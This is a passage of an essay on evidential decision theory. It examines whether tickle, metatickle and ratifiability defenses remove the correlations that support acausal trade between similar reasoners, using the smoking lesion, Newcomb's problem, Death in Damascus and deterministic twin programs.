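The agent's self-knowledge has to be very good to have this effect. Suppose introspection makes the agent 90% confident that it is friendly, but its choice could still reveal more about its disposition. The partner's probability of complying is then about 0.89 if the agent complies and 0.5 if it refuses. Complying is worth about 2.56 and refusing 2, so EDT still recommends complying. Refusing becomes better only when the agent is more than about 95% sure. If the partner's compliance were worth 100 instead of 4, the agent would have to be nearly 99.9% sure.

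These thresholds apply to uncertainty about the motive. Uncertainty about the motive's causes gives the agent no reason to comply. Suppose an agent feels warmly about trade, knows exactly how warmly, and knows that this feeling is the only way its disposition can affect its choice. It might still be only 70% confident that its disposition is friendly, because averse agents sometimes feel that way too. Its partner will then comply with probability 0.66 whatever the agent does, so refusing is better by 1.

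### The dilemma for evidentialists

The tickle defense therefore creates a dilemma for anyone who wants EDT to recommend both smoking and trade. In the illustration, the shared disposition is a common cause of the two agents' choices, just as the lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer. If self-knowledge screens off both correlations, EDT recommends smoking but also refusing the deal. If it screens off neither, EDT recommends complying with the deal but also abstaining from smoking, which is harmless in the example.

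Some defenders of EDT would welcome the loss of acausal trade. Eells used the tickle defense to bring EDT into line with the answers that causal theorists favour, and Oesterheld lists him among those who defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The dilemma is serious for people whose reason for favouring EDT is that it recommends taking one box or cooperating with a similar reasoner.

Someone who wants to both cooperate with similar reasoners and chew the gum could change theories. Oesterheld notes that Spohn's revised version of CDT and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommend both. Someone who would rather keep EDT has to show that self-knowledge removes the correlation in the medical cases but not the one between similar reasoners. Oesterheld attempts this by arguing that similar reasoners are related logically, not by a common cause like a gene. Ahmed also thinks that a prisoner's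 similarity to his partner may lie in how they reason and not just in what they want.

Oesterheld recommends "updatelessness" as another remedy for the postal worker's forecast, which ruined cooperation by revealing to each player what the others would do. Updatelessness means doing what one would have committed oneself to do before receiving the information. An agent could likewise act as it would have committed itself to act before examining its motives, but this helps only if that commitment is evidence that the partner has made a similar one. If the shared disposition works solely through a feeling that the agent hasn't yet had, it can't have influenced the commitment. The two commitments would have to be correlated through something else, such as similar reasoning about what to commit to.

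### Agents who don't know their own motives

Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, accepted that a fully rational agent would not face such a conflict between the theories, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Something besides her beliefs and desires might influence such a person's choice, or she might be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before she acts. The smoker who can't tell a strong urge from a mild one is in this position. EDT tells her to abstain, and most people would find that advice as absurd as they did before considering urges.

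*Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) suggests that every deliberating agent must lack some self-knowledge. If an agent is already certain what it will do, the alternative has a probability of zero, and EDT has no conditional probabilities with which to evaluate it. If the agent isn't certain, it lacks some self-knowledge. A defender can reply that the tickle defense requires an agent to know its motives, not its decision, just as a person can know every number in a column without yet knowing the total. This reply is less convincing for an agent whose motives settle the decision so directly that knowing them amounts to knowing what it will do.

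Some causes of a choice might escape introspection altogether. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, imagines a moviegoer who badly wants popcorn but has decided not to go for any, because he is nearly sure it has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the theatre flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen when and only when there is some, too quickly for anyone to notice consciously. He thinks he is so suggestible that he will change his mind and go if and only if this signal influences him. Going would then be a nearly certain sign of popcorn, so EDT recommends it. Sobel thinks the moviegoer should obviously stay in his seat, since he is nearly sure there is nothing to buy. Knowing that he wants popcorn doesn't remove the correlation, because he wants it whether or not the signal is there.

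Sobel mainly argues that the defense could fail even if it always removed the correlation. Smoking is better than abstaining with or without the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking once smoking and the lesion are independent. But going to the lobby is better only if there is popcorn, so the right choice still depends on how likely popcorn is. Sobel argues that an evidential reasoner could deliberate until the correlation vanished and end up wrongly convinced that there was popcorn. This doesn't help someone who wants to keep the deal, because refusing is better whatever the partner does. Once the correlation is gone, EDT recommends refusing however likely the partner is to comply.

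A hidden cause might also affect the agent's reasoning. Treutlein and Oesterheld, in a typology of Newcomb-like problems, note that a cause can influence a rational act through the agent's beliefs, desires or decision procedure. Knowing one's beliefs and desires doesn't screen off a lesion that works through the procedure. A contributor to the online discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* argued that a problem of this sort may be ill defined, because a person whose reasoning is impaired may be unable to carry out some of the strategies being considered. That seems too quick, because a lesion could make people more likely to accept an argument without making them unable to reject it, and a person could assign a probability to having such a lesion given the conclusion she reaches. EDT might then tell her to abstain. But this would be much less obviously bad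 advice, because the case now resembles Newcomb's problem, where intuitions are divided, more than it resembles an ordinary craving.

Whether a theory of rational choice can set imperfect agents aside depends on what one wants from it. Under EDT, an agent weighs outcomes by her own credences and utilities, and someone who doesn't know how much she wants a cigarette can't do that calculation. Assuming that she knows her desires is no stranger than assuming that she can multiply. But decision theorists usually ask what people should do given what they know, however limited that is. Nobody requires the smoker to find out whether she has the lesion before choosing, and the strength of her own craving may be just as hard for her to discover. Sobel quotes Eells himself as writing that "it is desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents." CDT can recommend smoking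 even if the smoker hasn't examined her own desires.

*Egan and Agents* proposes to build the screening off into the theory instead. When an agent knows that some feature of the world is causally independent of its act but correlated with it, the agent should consider how EDT would fare with the feature present and with it absent. If this test shows that treating the act as evidence would be misleading, the agent should calculate with fictive credences, which make the feature equally likely whichever act the agent performs. In the paper, this rule lets Coco eat his chocolate even if he has no idea why he wants it. But the partner's choice in an acausal deal is also causally independent of the agent's act and correlated with it. If the rule covers this choice too, it sets the evidential gap to zero, and the agent refuses the deal without having learned anything about itself.

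An evidentialist who rejects this amendment can point out that people have only limited knowledge of their own motives, so some correlation will usually remain for EDT to use. But it also remains for the smoker. In the original population, where 80% of people with the craving and 20% of people without it smoke, a person should smoke under EDT only if she is more than about 97% sure whether she has the craving. Someone who is 90% sure of her motives in both cases should keep the 1-and-4 deal and give up cigarettes.

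With larger stakes, the right choice under EDT can differ between the two cases. If the partner's compliance is worth 100, an agent who is 99% sure that it is friendly should still comply, while a person who is 99% sure that she has the craving should smoke. This difference is one of stakes rather than principle, since under EDT she should abstain again if she dreaded cancer ten times as much.

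## The metatickle defense: deliberation itself removes the correlation

The tickle defense requires a smoker to notice a craving and judge how strong it is. Eells's metatickle defense relies instead on what she learns by deliberating. To apply EDT, she has to supply her probabilities and utilities, and the calculation then shows her which act they currently favour. What she now knows about her beliefs, her desires and her current leaning is the metatickle. Eells argued that it captures whatever a common cause contributes to the act, even if she never feels an urge.

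Like the tickle defense, the metatickle defense works only if the common cause affects the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. In Newcomb's problem, as Huttegger explains, some feature of the chooser's mind must allow the predictor to forecast her choice. If that feature works through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what these are, taking one box gives her no further evidence that she will find the million.

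Eells also set aside causes that affect how the agent decides. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) quotes his reason, that the agent believes whatever made it rational, such as its training or genes, will overwhelm any influence of the common cause on which act it judges correct. This assumption is reasonable for a lesion that makes people want cigarettes. But two agents in an acausal deal may be correlated because the same training or design made them reason alike, and Eells's assumption excludes that possibility. An evidentialist who wants to preserve the case for the deal can object to the metatickle defense on this ground, before considering any model of deliberation.

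### Deliberating until nothing changes

In Eells's model, which he called continual conditional expected utility maximization, the agent repeats the EDT calculation. It evaluates its acts, leans towards the better one, notes that leaning, and evaluates the acts again, until its expected utilities, credences and leaning no longer change. Eells held that by then the agent would regard its act as evidence only about things the act could cause.

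The 1-and-4 deal might go as follows, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Evaluation | Partner complies if agent complies | Partner complies if agent refuses | Value of complying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| **Second** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| **Third** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Last** | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

At first the agent knows little about itself, and complying looks much better. It then learns that its beliefs and desires favour complying. A similar partner has probably reached the same result, so the agent now expects its partner to comply even if it refuses at the last moment itself. That makes refusing slightly better. The agent notices this and realises that its partner probably has too, so it becomes less confident that the partner will comply. As this continues, the agent's own act provides less and less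 evidence about the partner's choice, and eventually none. Refusing is then better by exactly 1, and learning that it favours refusing doesn't change the agent's mind again.

Sobel offered his popcorn case as an objection to this model. The moviegoer's first calculation favours going to the lobby, and each recalculation makes him surer that he will go, and so that there is popcorn. By the time going is no longer evidence of popcorn, he is nearly certain there is some, based only on his own calculations. Sobel suspected that Eells might have abandoned the tickle defense much earlier if he hadn't concentrated on problems with a dominant act.

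*Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) argues that ideal followers of EDT and CDT would also hope for different things when they have nothing to decide. For example, a bystander who profits when the partner complies isn't deliberating about whether to keep the deal, so no metatickle removes the correlation. The bystander may still be pleased to hear that the agent complied, because this is evidence that the partner did too.

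### Evaluating an act as if one had already decided

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* set out the standard version of EDT, proposed a shorter test. Suppose that you have finally decided on an act. If, on that supposition, carrying it out is at least as good as doing anything else instead, the act is ratifiable. Jeffrey's rule was to make ratifiable decisions, or, as he put it, to choose "for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." In symbols, with D(A) for the decision to perform *A*, the act *A* is ratifiable when

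V(A given D(A)) ≥ V(B given D(A))

for every alternative *B*. The test treats a decision as something separate from the act that follows it, so that an agent can ask what would happen if it decided to comply and then, for some reason, refused.

Jeffrey applied the rule to two prisoners who each think that the other will probably choose as they do. They serve four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Under ordinary EDT, each prisoner compares one year with four and should stay silent. But if a prisoner has decided to stay silent, he should expect that his partner has too. If a slip of the tongue then made him confess, the slip wouldn't be evidence about his partner's choice. He would therefore expect to go free by confessing, so silence isn't ratifiable. If he has decided to confess, he expects his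 partner to confess, and staying silent would mean ten years instead of four, so confessing is ratifiable.

The 1-and-4 deal has the same structure. If the agent supposes it has decided to comply, it expects its partner to comply, and refusing would give it 4 instead of 3. If it supposes it has decided to refuse, refusing gives it 0 and complying gives it −1. Only refusing is ratifiable. The agent doesn't have to go through Eells's rounds of evaluation to find this, and Sobel suggests that Jeffrey may have been drawn to the rule partly because less sophisticated agents could use it. But the rule replaces the instruction to maximize conditional expected utility, and an evidentialist who likes that instruction can reject the rule.

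The test also depends on what causes slips. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. The correlation then holds between acts as well as decisions. Even after deciding to refuse, an agent in the 1-and-4 deal would expect 3 if it somehow complied and 0 if it refused, so complying is ratifiable and refusing isn't. Jeffrey still thought the prisoners should confess, and he had given up his doctrine by the time he finished the second edition of his book in 1983.

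Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's variant is realistic. Since the test supposes that the decision is final, the slips have to be accidents, such as a stroke or a secret dose of truth serum, rather than changes of mind, and it is hard to see why one prisoner would have a stroke just when the other did. His objection seems right for human prisoners but less convincing for exact duplicates in identical surroundings, where anything that made one slip would make the other slip too.

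He preferred to use his popcorn case against Jeffrey's rule. If the moviegoer has decided to go to the lobby, he is nearly sure that there is popcorn, and an accident that kept him in his seat would be no evidence against that. Going is therefore ratifiable. If he has decided to stay but finds himself going anyway, the hidden signal has probably moved him, which means that there is popcorn. Staying is therefore not ratifiable. If he follows the rule, he goes to buy popcorn that he was nearly sure had sold out.

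A trader has a simpler complaint, which is that Jeffrey's test excludes changes of mind. The test supposes that the decision is already final, so only an accident, such as a stroke, could stop the agent from carrying it out. But an agent that wonders whether to back out of a deal is usually considering a change of mind, and a similar partner may be considering the same change.

### How deliberation can get stuck

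Eells and Jeffrey both describe where deliberation ends without showing that it gets there. In 1982 Brian Skyrms examined how it proceeds, and Huttegger reconstructs his model with two assumptions. At any moment the agent has some probability of finally choosing each act. The first assumption is that an act's probability rises as long as its expected utility is higher than the other's, because the agent treats its current evaluation as its best estimate of its final one. The second is that the evidential gap shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

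Without the shrinking, deliberation would almost always lead to one-boxing, or to complying with the deal, because the agent would learn only how likely it was to perform each act and the two conditional probabilities would not change. Skyrms added the shrinking to represent Eells's idea that an agent close to deciding knows its own attitudes.

The result isn't what Eells wanted. Let *x* be the agent's probability of refusing the 1-and-4 deal, and suppose that the gap is 0.64 when the agent is evenly undecided, as it was for the agents with a shared disposition, and that it shrinks according to the formula

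gap = 0.64 × 4x(1 − x)

Complying is better while the gap exceeds 1/4, which happens when *x* is between about 0.11 and 0.89. An undecided agent therefore leans towards complying, and *x* falls. When *x* reaches about 0.11, the gap is 1/4, the acts are equally good and deliberation stops. If *x* fell further, refusing would become better and *x* would rise again. The agent ends up certain to refuse only if it starts out more than about 89% likely to do so.

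Skyrms described such a person in Newcomb's problem as nearly convinced that one box is right but still troubled by "those nagging Eellsian doubts." EDT and CDT still disagree in this state, because EDT permits either act and CDT forbids taking one box. For a trader in this state whose partner is also 89% likely to comply, each act has an expected utility of about 2.67, far better than the 0 each agent gets if both refuse. This state also meets the condition for one of Spohn's dependency equilibria in which both acts remain possible.

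Eells replied that an agent may feel some urgency to act and so avoid indecision late in its deliberation. He argued that it would then take both boxes. Huttegger objects that haste or a tendency to procrastinate isn't among the preferences EDT applies to, so Eells has described a new theory instead of defending the old one. He also doubts that urgency favours two boxes over one. The deal example supports his doubt, because an agent stuck at *x* = 0.11 is much closer to certain compliance than to certain refusal.

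Skyrms was already generous to the metatickle defense in assuming that the gap shrinks as the agent approaches a decision. Jeffrey remarked that a prisoner who knows his decision knows nearly as much about the other's choice as he will know after acting. That can be true even if the gap doesn't shrink. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that both agents will comply and a 1% chance that both will refuse. It is then 99% sure that its partner will comply, but the gap is still 1. If the agent is sure that its partner is an exact copy in identical surroundings, the gap stays at 1 until one of the acts has a probability of zero. A trader would make this objection to Skyrms's model and to every other model in which deliberation closes the gap.

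### Letting the gap close separately

Huttegger thinks that Skyrms got stuck because he tied the disappearance of the correlation to certainty about the act. An agent could learn all there is to learn about its attitudes and still be undecided. Huttegger therefore keeps Skyrms's rule for the probabilities of the acts but lets the two conditional probabilities change by a rule of their own, which he calls the independence dynamics. While the partner's probability of complying differs between the two acts, the higher conditional probability falls and the lower one rises. Once they are equal, they stay equal. He names the set of states where they are equal the Eells-Jeffrey manifold. (A manifold is a smooth surface, here a flat slice through the space of the agent's possible states of mind.)

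A rough version in discrete rounds shows the effect on the deal. The agent starts with a 0.5 probability of refusing and a gap of 0.8. In each round, it changes that probability by a tenth of the difference in value between the acts, and then the gap halves.

| Round | Gap | Value of complying minus value of refusing | Probability of refusing after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
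| **2** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| **3** | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.24 |
| **4** | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.30 |
| **5** | 0.05 | −0.8 | 0.38 |

For two rounds the agent becomes more inclined to comply. Then the gap falls below 1/4, and the agent becomes less inclined to comply. By the twelfth round it is certain to refuse.

Skyrms's agent would have stopped at the turning point, where the two acts are equally good. Huttegger sees no reason for a sophisticated agent to stop there, because its act is still correlated with its partner's and it may still learn something by thinking further. Even if it did pause, any further narrowing of the gap would make refusing better and start it moving again, so its indecision is no longer stable.

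In the simplest version of Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities add up to 1, so the chooser in Newcomb's problem always ends up thinking that the million is as likely to be there as not. This is an artifact of the simplification. In his fuller model, the two probabilities can vary independently, and deliberation still leads to taking both boxes but can end with different opinions about what they contain. He shows this using only the directions in which the probabilities move, not their speeds, so it holds for a large class of deliberative processes. In the 1-and-4 deal, the agent therefore refuses whether it ends up expecting its partner to comply or to refuse.

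This answers Skyrms, but in the independence dynamics Huttegger assumes something a trader disputes, that the agent expects the correlation to be gone at the end of deliberation. He then works out what an evidential reasoner would do. The model isn't evidence that thinking about one's own attitudes makes a similar partner's choice independent of one's own.

Huttegger calls his proposal modest and describes when he thinks the assumption fails. Deliberation might repeat itself without producing new information. The agent may also be unable to reach some evidence by thinking, as when it believes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows more about how it decides than it does. It may then take one box. He doesn't find such beliefs irrational, but he thinks they put the agent in a peculiar position. In his terms, an agent acts with "integrity" if its choice depends only on its credences, its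 utilities and a decision rule that it regards as correct. He concludes that if a correlation remains after the agent has learned everything it can about its attitudes, it must believe that something else is influencing its choice. EDT and CDT conflict only for agents who expect to fall short of integrity in this way.

Lewis had objected that a decision theory should also serve agents who lack full self-knowledge. Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since its users must weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He wants to compare the best version of each theory, and a theory can't guide an agent who lacks access to the probabilities and utilities it requires. This access need not be conscious. He cites Robert Stalnaker's point that if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs. Huttegger adds that a causal theorist with a leftover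 correlation is also in an awkward position. She takes both boxes anyway, but she can't think that only her beliefs and desires determine what she does, so she may be right for the wrong reasons.

An evidentialist trader can accept some of this and still keep the deal by admitting to a lack of integrity. Real agents probably do have hidden influences on their choices, and a partner might share them. But the correlation that survives deliberation has to be strong enough to justify the deal. Huttegger points out that deliberation can change the decision without removing the correlation entirely. In the 1-and-4 deal, the agent refuses if deliberation brings the gap below 1/4 and keeps it there. If the partner's compliance were worth 100, the gap would have to fall below 1/100, which would be very hard to achieve through introspection.

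The more ambitious reply is that a correlation can remain even when nothing is hidden. Huttegger infers an outside influence from a leftover correlation, which makes sense for a gene or a better-informed predictor, but is less compelling if the partner applies the same decision rule to the same kind of inputs. Their shared influence would then be the rule itself, which is part of what Huttegger means by integrity.

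### When neither act is dominant

Khan tests Huttegger's approach on Death in Damascus. Death tells Tereza in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down where, and he is a reliable predictor of where she will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 to her, death is worth 0, and fleeing costs 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
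| **Tereza stays** | 0 | 10 |
| **Tereza flees** | 9 | −1 |

EDT without deliberation recommends staying, because Death will probably find her in either city and she may as well save the cost. CDT's advice is unstable, because as soon as she leans towards one city, she has reason to think that Death will be there and that the other is better. Some causal theorists recommend a mixed act in which a chance device sends her to Aleppo with probability slightly below one half. Khan asks whether Huttegger's evidential reasoner would arrive at that mixture.

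Let *s* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and *t* the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10t, so the two are equally good when

s + t = 0.9

Khan calls the states that satisfy this equation the plane of indifference. Staying is better above it and fleeing is better below it. What happens next depends on how self-knowledge removes the correlation. Khan thinks the most plausible way is for *s* and *t* to meet halfway, since both reflect Death's reliability and there is no reason to trust one over the other. She calls this the shortest-path independence dynamics. It leaves their sum unchanged, so Tereza can never cross the plane. She ends up certain to stay if she begins above it, and certain to flee if she begins below it.

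Other paths give different answers from the same starting point. Suppose Tereza is 99% confident that Death will be wherever she goes, so that *s* is 0.01 and *t* is 0.99. If *s* and *t* meet halfway at 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4. If *t* instead falls to 0.01 while *s* stays the same, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. Khan considers such a lopsided adjustment irrational, but Huttegger's rules allow it because they require only that the two probabilities approach each other.

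To end with the causal theorists' mixture, Tereza would have to start on the plane of indifference with exactly that probability of fleeing, and then deliberation would contribute nothing. If she started anywhere else, *s* and *t* would have to leave the shortest path and change at just the right speed to meet at the right point. Khan finds this contrived and concludes that the metatickle approach has not yet reconciled the two theories.

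Khan's comparison with Newcomb's problem suggests that this doesn't help the case for acausal trade. In Newcomb's problem, the two acts are equally good when the conditional probabilities differ by a fixed amount, whereas in Death in Damascus they are equally good when the probabilities have a fixed sum. In the 1-and-4 deal, the difference is *p* − *q* = 1/4. If *p* starts more than 1/4 above *q*, the two can't become equal without the gap passing through 1/4, whichever of them moves and however fast. Khan proves that the same is true of any problem with two acts and two states whose payoffs have the structure of Newcomb's problem. She also proves that the dependence on the starting point under the shortest path holds for a general version of Death in Damascus, as long as fleeing lowers the payoff by no more than survival raises it. She has not investigated larger problems.

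So a trader gains nothing by disputing how the gap closes in the 1-and-4 deal. How it closes would matter in a deal where each side's contribution is worth more if the other contributes too. Suppose an agent gets 3 if both comply and −1 if only it complies, as before, but gets 2 instead of 4 if only its partner complies. Refusing is no longer dominant. If *p* starts at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, and the two meet halfway at 0.55, complying is worth 1.2 and refusing 1.1. If they meet at 0.2, complying is worth −0.2 and refusing 0.4. An agent whose choice is no longer evidence about its partner's could therefore still have reason to comply, if it ends up confident enough that its partner will comply. CDT would also recommend complying at that level of confidence.

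## The reply that shared reasoning is not screened off

A lesion that makes people want cigarettes influences their choice through that desire. A smoker can notice the desire before she decides, and then smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Two agents who reason alike run the same decision procedure and reach the same decision. An agent can know every belief and desire that goes into the procedure without knowing its decision, because it learns that by deliberating. An evidentialist can therefore hold that self-knowledge removes the correlation in the medical cases but not the one between similar reasoners.

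Hofstadter made a related point with his example of pupils doing division. In a passage that Oesterheld quotes, Hofstadter concedes that it is misleading to speak of pupils "choosing" an answer, since they figure it out. A pupil can read both numbers and still not know the answer.

### Knowing the inputs but not the verdict

In an illustration with invented numbers, the two agents in the 1-and-4 deal run the same procedure on the same motives. Each has examined its motives thoroughly but has not finished deliberating, and has a credence of 0.5 that the verdict will be "comply". Each then carries out the verdict with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite by mistake. Their mistakes are independent.

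The arithmetic is the same as for the agents with a shared disposition. The partner complies with probability 0.82 if the agent complies and 0.18 if it refuses, so complying is again worth 2.28 and refusing 0.72. But in that example the agent could close the gap by noticing that it was friendly to trade. Here it already knows how friendly it is, and the gap is still 0.64:

| What the agent knows | Partner complies if agent complies | Partner complies if agent refuses | Evidential gap |
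|---|---|---|---|
| **Its motives** | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| **Its motives, and that the verdict is "comply"** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Its motives, and that the verdict is "refuse"** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Deliberation settles the verdict, though, and doesn't affect the mistakes. If the agent compares the two verdicts instead of the two acts, the case for complying gets slightly stronger. After the verdict "comply", each agent complies with probability 0.9, which has an expected value of 4 × 0.9 − 0.9 = 2.7. After the verdict "refuse", each complies with probability 0.1, which has an expected value of 0.3.

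The agent doesn't have to be sure that it shares a procedure with its partner. If it has credence *h* that they do, and otherwise thinks they share only the motives it has already examined, the gap is 0.64*h*, and it should comply if *h* is above about 0.39. Ahmed makes a similar argument about two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who face Newcomb's payoffs. Alice need only find it likely enough that they are alike in how they reason or carry out their decisions, and not just in an initial intuition about the game. With a thousand dollars at stake against a million, and the error rates above, *h* would only have to exceed about 1 in 640.

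### Deterministic twins

The mistakes in this illustration weaken the correlation, so here is a case without them. Two copies of one deterministic program run in identical simulated rooms, far apart, and receive the same inputs. Each cares only about its own payoff in the 1-and-4 deal. Whatever one copy does, the other does too, so the gap is 1. A copy could have a complete list of its beliefs and desires, and even a printout of its own code, without yet knowing whether it will comply. It could learn the answer from the printout only by working out what the code does with these inputs, which is what it is already doing.

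Deciding arbitrarily can break the correlation between the smoker's choice and the lesion, but not the correlation between the twins' choices. Suppose the smoker does a long multiplication and smokes if and only if the last digit is even. As long as she follows this rule, her craving doesn't influence whether she smokes, so her smoking is no evidence of the lesion. If a twin uses the same rule, its copy does the same multiplication and acts on the same digit. The twin can't avoid this by deciding in some other way, because its copy will decide that way too.

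The correlation between partners who are merely similar is more fragile than the twins'. Two people might both comply when they think carefully about the deal, yet diverge if each decides by whim, since one may base the choice on a multiplication and the other on a count of the birds outside. Their correlation is still relevant, because the deal depends on how well their choices match when they are considering its actual payoffs.

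Different inputs can also lead the twins to reason differently. Suppose one twin sees a lamp light up, which means the other has already chosen. It may start to think that its own choice comes too late to matter, while the other twin chose without seeing the lamp lit. The first twin then has to ask whether complying with the lamp on is evidence that its copy complied with the lamp off.

### Oesterheld's diagrams

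Oesterheld uses causal diagrams to contrast the medical cases with the copies. In the chewing-gum case, arrows run from the gene to both chewing gum and abscesses. In the diagram for similar reasoners, the agent's decision and a correlated decision both affect the payoff, and he says that the reasoning behind cooperation involves no common cause of everyone's decisions. He suggests that the correlation may be viewed as logical, since the agent's cooperation implies that all other implementations of its decision algorithm cooperate too. He concludes that a person can ignore correlations like the gene's without ignoring those between copies.

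That conclusion isn't enough for an evidential reasoner, because EDT has no rule that treats a logical correlation differently from one caused by a gene. Oesterheld therefore also needs the sprinkler argument to show that an EDT agent may chew gum. EDT can use the distinction between inputs and verdict, but not the one between the diagrams.

*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) makes a similar distinction without mentioning algorithms. In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the agent's decision. In a non-standard version, she makes her prediction come true by interfering with the decision. The paper argues that cases of genetically influenced choice are equivalent to the non-standard version, and that causal and "epistemic" theories, properly qualified, disagree only about the standard one. If this is right, a gene that leads someone to smoke influences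 her decision without anyone having foreseen the outcome of her reasoning. But that influence can go unnoticed, like the hidden signal in Sobel's popcorn case. A smoker who can't detect it still has to account for a correlation, whichever version of Newcomb's problem her case resembles.

### Partners who predict

What self-knowledge screens off in a prediction-based trade depends on what the partner looks at. One partner might read a questionnaire about the agent's attitude to trade and comply if the answers are friendly. An agent who remembers its answers already knows whether this partner will comply, so the gap is zero. Another partner might run the agent's procedure on the agent's motives and get the verdict right 90% of the time. If the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each verdict and makes mistakes at the same rate as before, the probabilities are again 0.82 and 0.18, and knowing its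 motives doesn't change them. This partner could have different values and reason differently about its own affairs, as long as its model of the agent reaches the agent's verdict.

An even better predictor might foresee the mistakes. If it forecasts what the agent will do, and is right 90% of the time whatever the verdict and whichever act follows, the partner complies with probability 0.9 if the agent complies and 0.1 if it refuses. These probabilities stay the same when the agent knows its verdict, so complying is worth 2.6 and refusing 0.4. A correlation with a predictor can therefore persist when the agent knows its verdict, even though that knowledge would end the correlation between similar reasoners. Sobel's complaint about prisoners who have simultaneous strokes applies here too, since a predictor that foresees accidents must know about much more than how the agent reasons.

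Ahmed has a case with no predictor at all. Bob has written down a proposition, *P*, which is that the past state of the world was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2 now. These are her payoffs:

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice takes Bet 1** | 10 | −1 |
| **Alice takes Bet 2** | 1 | −10 |

Bet 1 pays 9 more whether or not *P* is true, and Alice can't affect the past, so CDT recommends it. But if the past determines what she does, taking Bet 1 makes it certain that *P* is false and that she will lose 1, while taking Bet 2 makes it certain that she will win 1, so EDT recommends Bet 2. Alice could know all her desires without weakening this connection, because *P* is about which bet she takes, not what inclines her to take it. Only knowing which bet she was going to take would settle whether *P* is true.

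### Is logical correlation a common cause under another name?

A critic can point out that the calculation with 0.82 and 0.18 is the same whether a hidden disposition or a hidden verdict lies behind both acts. The twins also have an ordinary common cause, namely whoever copied the program.

For copies made from a single original, the critic is right, and Oesterheld himself gives an example. One morning, a perfectly reliable predictor tells a person that it will copy her atom by atom that night and have her play the donation game with her copies the next day, for a thousand times the usual stakes. It leaves her a book on how to use self-hypnosis to commit to any action. If she follows CDT and doesn't care about her copies, she should read the book and commit to cooperating, because every player the next day will inherit the commitment. The diagram for this case has arrows from the commitment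 to each player's decision, so the commitment is a common cause.

Most of the distant partners in ECL are not copied from anyone on Earth, so, as Oesterheld notes, a commitment of this kind would not give a follower of CDT a reason to cooperate with them. Calling the similarity between their reasoning and ours a common cause stretches the term to cover an abstract fact, such as what a certain procedure outputs for certain inputs.

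But an evidentialist can let the critic use "common cause" this broadly. In the illustration, the two acts are independent given the verdict, just as they were given the disposition, a pattern philosophers call a conjunctive fork. Eells originally assumed that common causes form conjunctive forks with their effects. *Common causes and decision theory* (1986), which he co-wrote, defends EDT without this assumption and concludes that the theory's presuppositions are about rational deliberation, not the nature of causality. A trader can use that conclusion for a purpose Eells didn't have in mind. If what matters is what deliberation reveals, calling the shared procedure a common cause doesn't show that an agent knows its output in time.

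This answer distinguishes the lesion from the twin by what the agent can find out, but some lesions may be undetectable. An evidentialist who gives this answer therefore has to accept that a smoker with an undetectable urge has the same kind of reason for abstaining as a twin has for complying.

### Can the agent introspect its verdict?

A defender of the metatickle can reply that the verdict is one more fact about the agent's own mind. Huttegger quotes Jeffrey's view that an agent acts on the credences and desirabilities it has at the end of deliberation, not on its initial ones. Those final attitudes, together with the agent's decision rule, imply the verdict. An agent that knows its final attitudes and its rule therefore knows the verdict, or can easily work it out, so the gap is zero.

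The illustration even seems to undermine itself. Once the agent finishes its calculation, it knows that its verdict is "comply", so its credence of 0.5 is out of date. Given that verdict, its partner will comply with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, so refusing is better by 1.

The evidentialist answers that the calculation was the deliberation, so the verdict it produces can't also be one of its premises. Eells's account, as Huttegger quotes it, is compatible with this answer, because its common cause supplies the beliefs and desires that go into a rational evaluation of the acts. Twins also share the evaluation itself, which neither has completed while still deliberating.

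If the agent does calculate again, the second calculation is part of its procedure, and its partner makes it too. The first result was then only a leaning, an input to the next round, and the agent has not yet reached a verdict. Noticing a leaning towards complying might raise the agent's credence that the verdict will be "comply" from 0.5 to 0.7, for instance, and the gap would still be about 0.6. The agent can track each leaning as it arises without knowing what its verdict will be.

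The defender of screening off can ask when the agent stops recalculating. If the agent always recalculates, "refuse" is the only answer it would keep after doing so, as in Jeffrey's ratifiability test. To avoid this result, the evidentialist must defend a procedure that stops once it has an answer.

EDT gives the agent a reason to stop deliberating if the agent treats stopping as a further decision that its partner shares, because stopping is then evidence that the partner stops too. In the illustration, two agents who act on the verdict "comply" can each expect 2.7, while two who reconsider until they reach "refuse" can each expect 0.3. But the agent can use this evidence only while it doesn't know whether it will stop, so the defender can raise the same objection about that decision. The evidentialist has the stronger argument if deliberation ends in action, but the defender does if the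 agent still has time to reconsider after reaching its answer, especially in a problem as simple as the 1-and-4 deal, where another round takes only a moment.

### Does the reply still belong to EDT?

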